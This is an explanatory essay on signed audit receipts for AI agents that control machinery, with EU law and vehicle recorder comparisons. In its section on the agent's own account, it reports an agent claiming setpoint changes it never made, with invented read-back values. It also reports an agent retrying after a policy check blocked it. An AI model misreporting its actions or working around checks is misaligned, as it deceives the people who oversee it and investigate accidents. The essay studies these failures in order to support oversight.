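# Audit receipts for physical actions taken by AI systems

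## What an action receipt is and why a tool-call log is not enough

An action receipt is a signed record of one action by an AI agent. It lets people outside the organisation that ran the agent check that nobody has altered the record. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools. These tools act on machinery, by moving a robot arm, opening a valve or changing a plant's target temperature. Each action starts as a tool call, a structured request that the agent sends to software, with a tool name and arguments.

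When a machine controlled by an agent hurts someone or spoils a batch, investigators have to work out what the agent ordered, who allowed it, what the machine did and what happened around it. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, asks "what actually happened, and who can prove it?" and observes that the answer today usually comes from the party that ran the agent. Toraman submitted this proposal as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and the IETF has not adopted it. SCITT is an IETF framework for registering signed statements in a log that outsiders can check.

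An action receipt proves only that the holder of a particular key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. Other evidence is needed to establish whether the record was true when the issuer signed it.

### One command, from text to motion

An invented but realistic example is a robot arm in a work cell that it shares with people. An agent tells the arm to carry a part 0.6 m in 4 s. The arm may not move faster than 0.25 m/s or press on anything with more than 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. A zone where people stand begins 0.3 m to one side of the straight path.

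The model has a task description and whatever readings the surrounding software has put in its prompt. It can't see the cell unless a tool returns a view of it. The command begins as a text request to a tool, such as `move_part` with a distance and a duration, and nothing has moved when the model writes it.

Software then receives the tool call. It can record exactly what arrived, when, and under whose credentials, and it can refuse the call. If it accepts, it passes the request to the controller, the conventional software and electronics that turn a request into motion and enforce low-level limits. The controller plans a path, sets the speed at each point along it, and drives current through the motors. Sensors measure the joint angles, and the motor current gives a rough estimate of the force. This stage therefore produces two sets of positions, those the controller commanded and those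 the joints reached, which can differ if the load is heavy or a gear is worn.

Joint positions do not show what happened to the part, or to a person standing next to it. If the gripper drops the part halfway, the arm can still finish its path with every joint angle correct. Toraman makes the general point that telemetry from a motor or controller is not, on its own, an observation of the object. Observing the object requires a camera over the cell, a scale under the target tray, or a witness.

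Toraman distinguishes three claims about the move. The first is that a named person approved this exact action before it ran. The second is that the controller returned a final status such as "succeeded", which is a reported outcome. The third is that the intended effect occurred, as observed by an identified witness using a criterion fixed beforehand. When that witness is a sensor or person other than the controller, the result is an observed outcome. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and a receipt in Toraman's format establishes none of them. Even its verdict `EXECUTED` means only that the software at the agent's end dispatched or attempted the action.

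### Hash, signature and envelope

A hash is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data. In practice, changing even one bit of the data changes the hash. A small receipt can therefore identify a very large file, such as camera footage, because whoever holds the footage later can recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes receipts that are 467 bytes each, whatever the size of the action, because they contain hashes of the inputs and outputs instead of the data. However, a hash is no use once someone has deleted the footage.

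A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The issuer, who signs the record, keeps one key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the record. The other key is public, and anyone can use it to check that the signature matches both the record and the key. The person checking, called the verifier, might be an investigator, an insurer or a court's expert, and needs no access to the agent or to the company that ran it. A valid signature does not show that the issuer is honest. According to *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions on a local machine, its receipts cannot "independently prove the host's execution order or honesty".

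The operating envelope is the set of limits in force for an action, such as speed, force, place, time and permitted tools. For the arm, these are the 0.25 m/s speed limit, the 50 N force limit, the edge of the zone, and the hours and tools the operator has allowed. An investigator needs the envelope as it stood when the action took place, because anyone with access can edit a configuration file after an accident.

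### What the log line leaves open

Most agent software already keeps a log. For the move in the example, a bare log line might look like this:

```
2026-11-12T14:03:11Z  move_part  {"distance_m": 0.6, "duration_s": 4}  "Part moved."  isError: false
```

The contents of a tool-call log follow the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common specification for connecting AI models to tools. A request contains a tool name and arguments, and in the simplest case the response contains some text and an error flag.

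Suppose a worker standing in the zone ends up with a broken wrist. The worker's lawyer will want to know who told the agent to move the part and whether anyone approved the move. Helixar Labs, which has published a format for recording such chains of instruction, lists an industrial arm striking a worker among its intended cases. The lawyer will also want to know whether the worker was already in the zone when the arm started moving, whether any sensor detected a person there, who keeps this log, and whether the employer could have edited it on the evening of the accident.

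An insurer is interested more narrowly in whether the cell ran with the limits the policy assumed, whether somebody had relaxed them, and whether the fault lay with the agent, the tool software, the controller or a brake due for replacement.

The engineer wants to know the arm's path, top speed, contact force and starting pose, and the weight in the gripper. For speed, the log line gives only an average of 0.15 m/s (0.6 m in 4 s), which is under the 0.25 m/s limit. The top speed also depends on how long the arm takes to speed up and slow down, which the log line doesn't record. If the arm speeds up steadily for *t* seconds and slows down steadily for the same time, its top speed is 0.6 / (4 − *t*). That is 0.20 m/s when *t* is 1 s, but 0.30 m/s when *t* is 2 s, which breaks the limit. The move stays within the limit only if *t* is 1.6 s or less.

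The path is a bigger problem because a check on average speed would pass a move that had reached the place where people stand. An arm that swings out to the edge of the zone at the midpoint and comes back, in two straight legs, travels about 0.85 m but averages only 0.21 m/s.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call an action covered if it appears in the record, and recoverable only if enough fields survive to reconstruct it. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule. The `move_part` call is covered, but "Stay out of the zone" depends on the arm's position over time, which this log does not contain. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the log whether the agent complied, and more records of the same kind would not help.

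A tool-call log can also leave out context. For example, the software might refuse the agent's request to make the move in 2 s, because that needs at least 0.30 m/s, and then accept a second request for 4 s. A log of only successful calls would not show that the second request was a retry. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier draft. They point out that without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell ordinary work from a retry that got around the policy.

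One remedy is to log more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, and that those who deploy agents protect the logs against tampering. That would answer several of the lawyer's questions. But reasoning traces come from the agent, and evidence from a working plant now shows how much an agent's statements about its own actions can differ from the facts.

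### Why the agent's own account will not do

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) set out to study how much an agent gains from written knowledge of the plant it operates. Their plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, uses commercial equipment under an industrial controller to supply the kind of very dry air that industrial dry rooms need.

In 14 live runs, Joo and Kim gave an agent a goal and permission to change one setpoint, a target value that the controller tries to hold. In eight runs it had to raise the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber into a band between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. They didn't tell the agent which setpoint it could change or how far, so it had to learn that from refusals. Every command went through a safety layer, which used the same code in every run. The layer checked whether the setpoint was on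 the permitted list, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently written to the plant, and whether the change was too large or came too soon. If a command passed these checks, the layer wrote the value and read it back. It recorded every command, accepted or refused. Every ten minutes, a program prompted the agent to continue.

The agents brought the air into the target band in 12 of the 14 runs, but the safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of the refused commands requested a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine would have exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step.

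In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported changes that had never happened. In one temperature run, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes during that time. For four of them, it included a value supposedly read back from the plant. The agent twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

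Joo and Kim also had two AI judges check the factual claims in each response against that turn's prompt and tool outputs. Across the GLM-5.2 runs, the share of unsupported claims ranged from 24% to 68%. It ranged from 4% to 19% with gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model that took readings from the plant in every turn. In two of the GLM-5.2 runs, the program added current readings to each prompt and asked again if the model answered without calling a tool. In those two runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, against 47% to 59% in comparable runs without that help, though the two runs were also shorter.

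A claim counted as "unsupported" in these percentages may still be true, since it may rest on something the agent read an hour earlier. The percentages also depend on a scoring rule that Joo and Kim settled while the runs were under way, and on a main judge, gpt-5.6-sol, that was also one of the agents. The judges agreed closely on whole runs, but their turn-by-turn agreement fell just below the registered threshold. These limitations don't affect the finding about phantom setpoint changes, because the safety layer's log contains no such commands and no setpoint changed by any other route.

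The invented read-back values are the worrying part for accident investigators, because "Moved 0.6 m, peak speed 0.19 m/s, no contact" looks like a measurement even if the arm never moved. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) turns a similar idea into an automatic check. The model requests a tool call, and a separate program, the runtime, carries it out. For every call, the runtime writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, a count of results, a few extracted facts and the time, and seals it with a key that the model never sees. The model must tag each factual claim in its answer with the receipt it relies on, and a checker looks up that receipt. If the receipt doesn't exist, the model made up the call. If the receipt has three results and the answer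 mentions five, the model misstated the results.

To test this, Basu built 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish, planted an error in 1,200 of them and left 600 clean. The checker caught 91% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean cases, at a cost of about 12 ms per response. The best of the rival methods, a classifier that looks for suspicious features in the response, managed 68% with 10% false alarms. The results by type of error were as follows:

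| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu planted 200 errors of each type, so the six rates should average out to the headline figure of 91%. They average 87%, so the headline figure is probably a little high. The ranking is still encouraging, because invented tool calls, the error that occurred in the Korean plant, have the highest rate. The result has not been tested on machinery. Basu used synthetic scenarios with simulated tools, and warns that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

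These receipts have weaknesses as evidence for outsiders. Each is sealed with an HMAC, a code that depends on one shared secret key, so anyone who can check a receipt could also have forged it. That is acceptable when a program checks its own model, but not in court. Basu's formula for the code also covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the count and the extracted facts, which the checker compares with the model's claims, although Basu lists the count among the protected fields. Someone could change the count or the facts without invalidating the code, and only a person who still had the raw output could tell.

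A correctly sealed receipt can also contain bad data. Basu's checker was correct 98.7% of the time when it rated a response as fully verified, and most of the remaining errors came from tools returning incorrect results. Similarly, a robot arm with a badly calibrated joint sensor would produce valid receipts that record the wrong position.

Figuera objects that the runtime's receipts cannot protect anyone against a dishonest operator, because whoever runs the agent also owns the runtime and can falsify a record before the runtime seals it. The same objection applies to the safety layer's log in the plant. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the agent's call sign the receipt with its own key. That makes good sense when the service is a bank or an airline. In a factory, however, the employer often owns the agent, the tool software and the arm, so it may still control the signature.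 Figuera says no service has yet adopted the scheme.

### Flight recorders, ethical black boxes and the formats of 2026

Aviation dealt with a version of this problem by introducing flight data recorders on larger aircraft in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). The early recorders stored the time, navigation data, control surface positions and the pilots' control movements, and modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters. Road vehicles also have event data recorders, with a standard published in 2004.

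*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots keep a continuous record of sensor data and internal status to help investigators find out why a robot had caused an accident. The 2022 draft standard by Winfield and colleagues specifies time-stamped sensor readings, the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, and separate fields for the position demanded of each actuator and the position it reached. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. The standard offers little protection against tampering, because each record ends in a non-cryptographic checksum, which can detect a damaged file but not a deliberate forgery. Once the storage is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records.

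The 2026 proposals start instead with the seal. Jing Zhang's *Right to History* (2026) argues that builders of agent systems have made "the policy layer but not the evidence layer", meaning that they have many ways to limit an agent but no lasting record that an outsider could verify. Besides Toraman's, the drafts before the IETF that address this gap include Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), which records decisions to allow or refuse a tool call; Emirdag's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026); and *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (2026), by an author who goes by xkumakichi. Sirkkavaara's *Vaara Receipt* (2026) covers any autonomous action and treats a tool call as one case. Gomes Marques's *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (2026) ties the fields to European and American rules,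 and Sahu's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) adds another format.

All of these are individual drafts. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and posting one does not imply IETF endorsement. *A SCITT Profile for Physical-Site Engagement Receipts* (Wilder, 2026) is the proposal closest to the case of the arm in the work cell. Its receipts describe physical work at a particular site under a defined operating envelope. The September 2026 revision expires on 6 March 2027, so anyone building on it should first check for a newer one.

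## What the law already requires machines to record

Nobody has to follow those drafts. Product safety law determines which records a machine builder must keep, and two statutes matter for a robot arm in Europe. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. The Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for most things with a drive and moving parts. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the two fit together, so older guidance is often wrong about who has to log what.

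The log line in the arm example is dated 12 November 2026, before either statute's recording duties apply. The Machinery Regulation's duties begin on 20 January 2027, and the AI Act's follow in December 2027 and August 2028.

### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to monitor it after sale and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so it sets none for systems that move machinery. The biometric logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched,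 the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control, so if the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the employer might have little more than a tool-call log. Six months is short for an injury claim. If the arm broke the worker's wrist in November and a lawyer first wrote in June, both companies might already have lawfully deleted their logs.

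The Omnibus postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready in time. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that opens valves in a public water supply could be in the first group, since Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

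A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's current wording with additions and deletions marked.

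### Machinery has moved to its own law

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply alongside the product law for products in Section A, but almost none of them apply to products in Section B. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 still apply, along with three more on testing and regulatory sandboxes under certain conditions. The logging requirements in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) are not included, so an AI system that is high-risk because of its role in machinery has no direct logging duty under the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, also explains the move in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* as a way to exclude the AI Act's technical obligations.

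Most of the duties are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation (the AI Act has a separate Annex III). The additions must reflect Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act and Section 2 of its Chapter III, which contains Article 12. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

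Article 26(6) is missing from that list. The maker of the arm will have to provide for logs and their retention, but the Omnibus does not require an equivalent duty for the employer who runs it. That is a serious gap for accident investigation, because the employer often holds the records and has a reason to lose them. The Commission might try to close the gap, since it has to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. However, the Machinery Regulation deals with the design and sale of machines, so a duty on factory owners would fit poorly there. National law looks more promising, because Article 5 of the Regulation lets member states set requirements to protect workers who use machinery.

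These requirements apply to high-risk systems, and the agent in the example may not be one. An AI system in machinery is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to its recitals, which explain the law's intent, systems meant solely for automation or performance optimisation don't have a safety function.

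An agent that tells an arm where to put parts looks like automation, and the argument then depends on what happens when the agent fails. The maker can argue that a bad request endangers nobody if the controller limits the arm to 0.25 m/s and keeps it out of the zone whatever the agent requests, but not if only the agent's choice of path keeps the arm away from people. Records of refused commands would be useful evidence because they show whether the controller's conventional limits hold.

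### Records under the Machinery Regulation

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation applies to makers whether or not they use AI. Section 1.1.9, on corruption of software and data, requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in its software or in hardware that gives access to software on which the machine's legal compliance depends. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. It must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep that information easily accessible at all times. The section sets no retention period.

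Section 1.2.1, on control systems, sets two retention periods. The first is five years, for a tracing log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service. The period runs from the upload, which makes sense for software. But if a technician raises the arm's speed limit in a settings menu and uploads nothing, it is unclear from the text when the five years begin. A cautious designer would count from the intervention.

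The second period, one year from collection, applies to data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. The duty covers only machines whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving" and whose makers designed them to work with different degrees of autonomy. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot arm that learns from its own work would presumably qualify, but it is debatable whether one commanded by a language model with fixed weights would.

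Even where the duty applies, it covers only the safety system's decisions. In the Korean plant described earlier, that might include the safety layer's 25 refusals, if its makers had designed the layer to protect people, but not the agent's reasons for attempting the actions it refused. In the work cell, it might include the decision to slow the arm when a scanner detects someone, but not the agent's decision to move the part.

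Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine conforms to Annex III, after a reasoned request from a competent national authority. Neither an injured worker's lawyer nor an insurer is such an authority, so this provision gives them no right of access, although a court may have separate powers to order disclosure. Makers can still record more than the minimum and agree in the sales contract who may see it.

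The Regulation also comes close to requiring an operating envelope. The maker must establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine may change settings in ways that could create a hazard. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. But no provision requires a record showing that each action stayed within these limits.

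All these duties fall on the manufacturer, which the Regulation defines more broadly than everyday usage does. A company that builds a machine for its own use is a manufacturer, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, takes on a manufacturer's obligations. An employer who buys an ordinary robot arm and connects it to an AI agent should therefore check whether the original maker foresaw the connection. If the maker did not, and the connection creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires new guards, changes to the safety system, or measures for stability and strength, the employer may become the manufacturer and take on the recording duties.

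### The logging standards

Neither statute explains what a good log entry looks like, but two standards are meant to help. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, describes the capabilities a logging system should have and an information model for the events it records. It is designed for use with a risk management process, and ISO circulated it as a draft international standard in 2025. EN 18229-1, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing for the AI Act, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

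These two standards gain legal weight once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows a cited European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Under the Omnibus, makers of machinery with high-risk AI can use standards cited under the AI Act for this presumption until the Machinery Regulation has its own. The Omnibus gives late standards as a reason for its new dates, so a designer should check the status of both documents before relying on them. Both are general standards for many kinds of AI system, so they are unlikely to specify how often a robot arm should record its speed or contact force.

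### Cars as a model

Regulators have settled what road vehicles must record, using two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the automated system was driving and what it did.

In the United States, Part 563 of Title 49 of the federal regulations sets rules for event data recorders in light vehicles that have them, but doesn't require vehicles to have one. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety puts the share of vehicles with recorders at over 99%, according to *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. New cars in the EU must have a recorder, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the approval rules.

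Under Part 563, the American recorder saves its data when a crash changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 ms, or when an air bag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys. The speed threshold works well for collisions between cars but badly for collisions with pedestrians. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries them along, the car loses only about 2 km/h, so the rule doesn't require a record unless a restraint deploys. An industrial arm can likewise break a wrist while barely slowing down, so a designer shouldn't rely on a sudden change in speed as the only trigger.

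The recorder must store fifteen data elements, including the change in velocity, the speed shown to the driver, the accelerator, the brake, the driver's seat belt and the air bag timings. Steering is compulsory only if the car already stores it. During the crash, the recorder takes 100 velocity readings a second for up to a quarter of a second. For the period before the crash, the rule originally required only two readings a second for five seconds, about ten readings of each quantity. A study for Congress found in 2022 that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvre at junctions or when a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to ten readings a second for 20 seconds, about 200 readings.

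Manufacturers were to comply by September 2027, but they objected. Cars hold the pre-crash data in temporary memory and must copy it to permanent memory even if the crash cuts the power, so recording more data requires larger memory chips and capacitors. The 2026 rule phases in the requirement, which will apply to 25% of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028, then 50%, then 75%, and all of them from September 2031. NHTSA estimates that this saves the industry between $36 million and $90 million before discounting. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay and argued that the change needs little extra memory and minimal software work.

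Receipts can also be lost when the power fails. If a work cell writes its only receipt after the arm has stopped, an accident that cuts the power could leave no record of what the arm did.

None of the elements in Part 563 shows whether a person or a computer was driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the UN system, called a DSSAD, must record a time-stamped event whenever automated driving starts or stops, the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for, or the system falls back to a safe response. It also records a time series of vehicle dynamics and sensor information around triggers such as collisions.

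These requirements started with automated lane keeping and have since spread to driverless vehicles. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They include UN Regulation No. 185, which covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership, expected the rules to enter into force in late July (*UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A status report listed by GlobalAutoRegs places the DSSAD guidance in an annex of the new regulation and the general requirements in the main text.

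An April 2026 correction to the draft required camera images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The June version changed the data recording specifications again, so the figure in the adopted text may differ.

| | US event data recorder | UN data storage system for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crash above a threshold, or deployment of a restraint | Changes in who is driving, departures from design conditions, fallback responses, collisions |
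| Fields | 15 compulsory elements on the car's motion, controls and restraints | Time-stamped events; vehicle dynamics and sensor information around a trigger |
| Sampling rate | 2 per second before a crash, rising to 10; 100 per second for velocity change during it | None for events, which get one entry each |
| Duration | 5 s before a crash, rising to 20 s; up to 0.25 s of velocity change during it | Event log whenever the system is in use; images from 7 s before to 7 s after a trigger in the April 2026 draft |

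The UN system is the better model for an agent. The events it records have close equivalents for an agent controlling a robot arm, such as when the agent takes over from an operator with a hand-held control, the arm leaves its operating envelope, or the controller makes a protective stop. The UN system is also more useful to outsiders. The UN guidance requires that the data be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, even when the data is stored outside the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, adds the expectations that the data be kept for a defined period and protected against tampering.

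The American rule is weaker on tampering. A group from the engineering body IEEE warned NHTSA that third parties could delete or take data through a car's diagnostic port, and asked the agency to adopt an IEEE standard that locks the data with encrypted keys. The amendments to Part 563 do not require such a lock.

The UN's data recording system was built mainly to monitor safety and to identify when a vehicle's automated system was in control. In 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the data could also serve liability purposes but that this was not the primary goal, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

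### What this leaves for the arm

The table lists the duties. The AI Act rows apply directly to high-risk systems outside machinery, such as the agent in the water supply, and the vehicle rows are for comparison.

| Duty | Who bears it | Data | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider | Events relevant to risk, monitoring after sale and operation | At least 6 months |
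| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | The same logs, if under its control | At least 6 months |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.9 | Manufacturer | Interventions in software, configuration and some hardware; identity of installed safety software | No period stated |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | Manufacturer | Interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | 5 years after upload |
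| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | Manufacturer of a self-evolving machine | Safety-related decisions of software safety systems | 1 year after collection |
| Commission's additions to Annex III, due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Manufacturer of machinery with high-risk AI | Must reflect AI Act Articles 12 and 19 | Must reflect Article 19 |
| US Part 563 | Vehicle manufacturer, if it fits a recorder | 15 elements on a crash | Locked against overwriting after an air bag deployment |
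| UN rules on automated driving | Vehicle manufacturer | Control changes, fallbacks, data around triggers | A defined period |

Suppose the arm produces a receipt for each move, with the tool call, the decision to accept it, the controller's software version and a hash of the speed and force limits. The receipt would supply some of the required items. The acceptance or refusal could count as a safety-related decision, and the machine must already provide the software version. Receipts for refused calls, such as the request to finish the move in 2 s, would also fit the AI Act's category of events that help to identify a risk.

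Receipts for moves can't replace the log of interventions, because people change settings between moves. If a technician raised the speed limit from 0.25 to 0.35 m/s at 13:50, the receipt for the 14:03 move would contain the hash of the new limits but no record of the change. That record belongs in the log under section 1.1.9. Each receipt could include the identifier of the latest log entry, so that an investigator can go from one to the other.

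None of these rules explicitly requires the arm's maker or the employer to record who approved this move, what limits applied to it, the arm's path and top speed, or whether anyone was standing in the zone when it began. They also don't require a camera or another independent sensor to confirm where the part ended up. The Machinery Regulation calls for adequate protection of data critical to compliance, but it doesn't require a signature that an outsider could check. An employer could keep an unsigned log on its own server for the full five years and still be unable to convince the worker's lawyer that nobody had edited it.

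## Recording the command, who authorized it and the limits in force

No law lists the fields of a receipt for a physical action, so the designer has to choose them. The questions people ask after an accident are a good guide. Many of them are about what the agent ordered, who allowed it and which limits applied, all of which is information the software already holds before the machine moves. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that an audit has to link intent, delegation, authorization and execution, and that isolated system events are not enough.

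### What the agent ordered

An investigator will want to know whether the agent that moved the part was the one the employer had tested. A name such as `cell4-planner` isn't enough to establish this, because it stays the same when a vendor replaces the model behind it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) therefore requires a software version as well as an agent identifier, and makes the model's name optional. *HDP-P* (Helixar Labs, 2026), a vendor's proposal for robots and other physical systems, adds a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

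A hash of the weights can identify a model that runs on the factory's own computer. A customer who uses a vendor's hosted model can't access the weights and can record only the name and date the vendor gives. Rewriting the agent's instructions doesn't change the weights, so the receipt also needs a hash of the instructions and the tool list. Sharif suggests recording this hash at the start of each session.

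The next items to record are the tool and its exact arguments. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agent asked for something dangerous or the software turned a harmless request into a dangerous command. Toraman and Sharif both ban raw arguments from the receipt and store a hash instead, because receipts are shared with outsiders and arguments can be private.

For a robot arm, hashing the command's arguments does little to hide them. If distances run up to 2 m in millimetre steps and durations up to a minute in tenths of a second, there are only 1.2 million combinations, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. Toraman acknowledges this and offers a hash that depends on a secret key, but an outsider can't check it without the key. Toraman's format also lets each issuer decide exactly what goes into the hash, so an investigator who has the arguments might still fail to reproduce it.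 Distances and durations are rarely secret, so it is better to write them out where the format allows. Otherwise the issuer should store them beside the receipt, with a description of how it computed the hash.

Decimals can also invalidate a signature, because programs write the same decimal in different ways and a signature fails if one character changes. Toraman's format rejects any number that is not an integer, and *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) recommends integers or text. A receipt should therefore record the arm's 0.6 m as 600 mm or as the text "0.6".

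The arguments may still leave out something important. For example, `move_part` has a distance and a duration but no direction, so the tool software must have chosen the target. The receipt should contain both the request and the command the software made from it. In *DynaHarness* (2026), a robot system from Nanyang Technological University and Nanjing University, a language model names a skill and its object without giving coordinates, and a separate program calculates the physical parameters. If such a robot goes to the wrong place, an investigator needs both the request and the command to find out whether the model or the separate program chose that place.

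The machine's identity connects the receipt to everything else known about that arm, such as its calibration and the brake that was due for replacement. An everyday name is not enough, because an agent can match it to the wrong device. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a session on 4 May 2026 at an X-ray facility in Berkeley, where a scientist asked an agent to build a control panel for several motors. The agent matched "LL Z" to the wrong device without flagging any doubt, and the scientist had to correct it. A receipt containing only "LL Z" would not have shown that mistake. Helixar Labs identifies a machine by its serial number and work cell, and recommends tying the identifier to a security chip because a network address alone gives a weaker guarantee.

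### Who allowed it

If the word "allowed" appears in the receipt for the 14:03 move, it could mean that a rule permits every slow move in that cell or that an operator reviewed and approved this particular move. The worker's lawyer will treat these two cases very differently.

Toraman's format has a field that records whether the authority behind an action was a human, a service, a policy or a simulation. The field doesn't identify the specific authority. A separate optional field names an approver, but the issuer fills it in, and the name need not correspond to any key. Toraman points out that a receipt passes verification even if it names someone who never held a key.

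Better evidence of who authorized an action requires the approver to sign a decision about that exact action with a personal key that the employer registered beforehand. A verifier can then check that the decision was signed with that key, but the signature doesn't show whether the approver held the signing device at the time or read what was on the screen.

A receipt should have separate entries for the policy that allowed the action and any person who approved it. The policy entry needs the policy's identifier and a hash of its text. The person entry needs either the signed approval or an explicit "none", because an empty field could mean that nobody approved the action or that the software cannot record approvals.

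Standing permission for a type of work is narrower than a general rule but broader than approval of one move. In HDP-P, for example, a person grants it by signing a delegation token. The token describes the work ("Pick and place parts in assembly cell 3") and lists the permitted tools, the arm's serial number, the hash of the model's weights, a force limit of 50 N, a speed limit of 0.25 m/s and the zones the arm must avoid. It also specifies whether the agent may pass its authority to other agents or robots. Before each action, software checks the signature, compares the hash with the running model, and checks that the action is within scope. For actions that are hard to undo, the software must also ask the person to confirm.

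Helixar Labs' scheme doesn't require that confirmation for moving a part from one place to another. The lawyer could see from the token who delegated the work, but no one would have checked the 14:03 move before it happened. The proposal is at version 0.1, and Helixar Labs supports it with a demonstration and scenarios it calls hypothetical.

### Permissions that work once

An operator's approval of a particular move quickly becomes outdated. If the operator approves a move at 14:02 because the zone is empty, and the agent acts at 14:20, a worker may have walked in. The approval should expire within seconds. It should also contain a hash of the exact command. Otherwise, the agent could use approval for a 4-second move to make the same move in 2 seconds.

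It must also work only once. `move_part` takes a distance relative to the arm's current position, so a second run carries the part another 0.6 m, to a place nobody approved. A tool that took a fixed target position would be safer, because repeating the command would leave the arm where it was.

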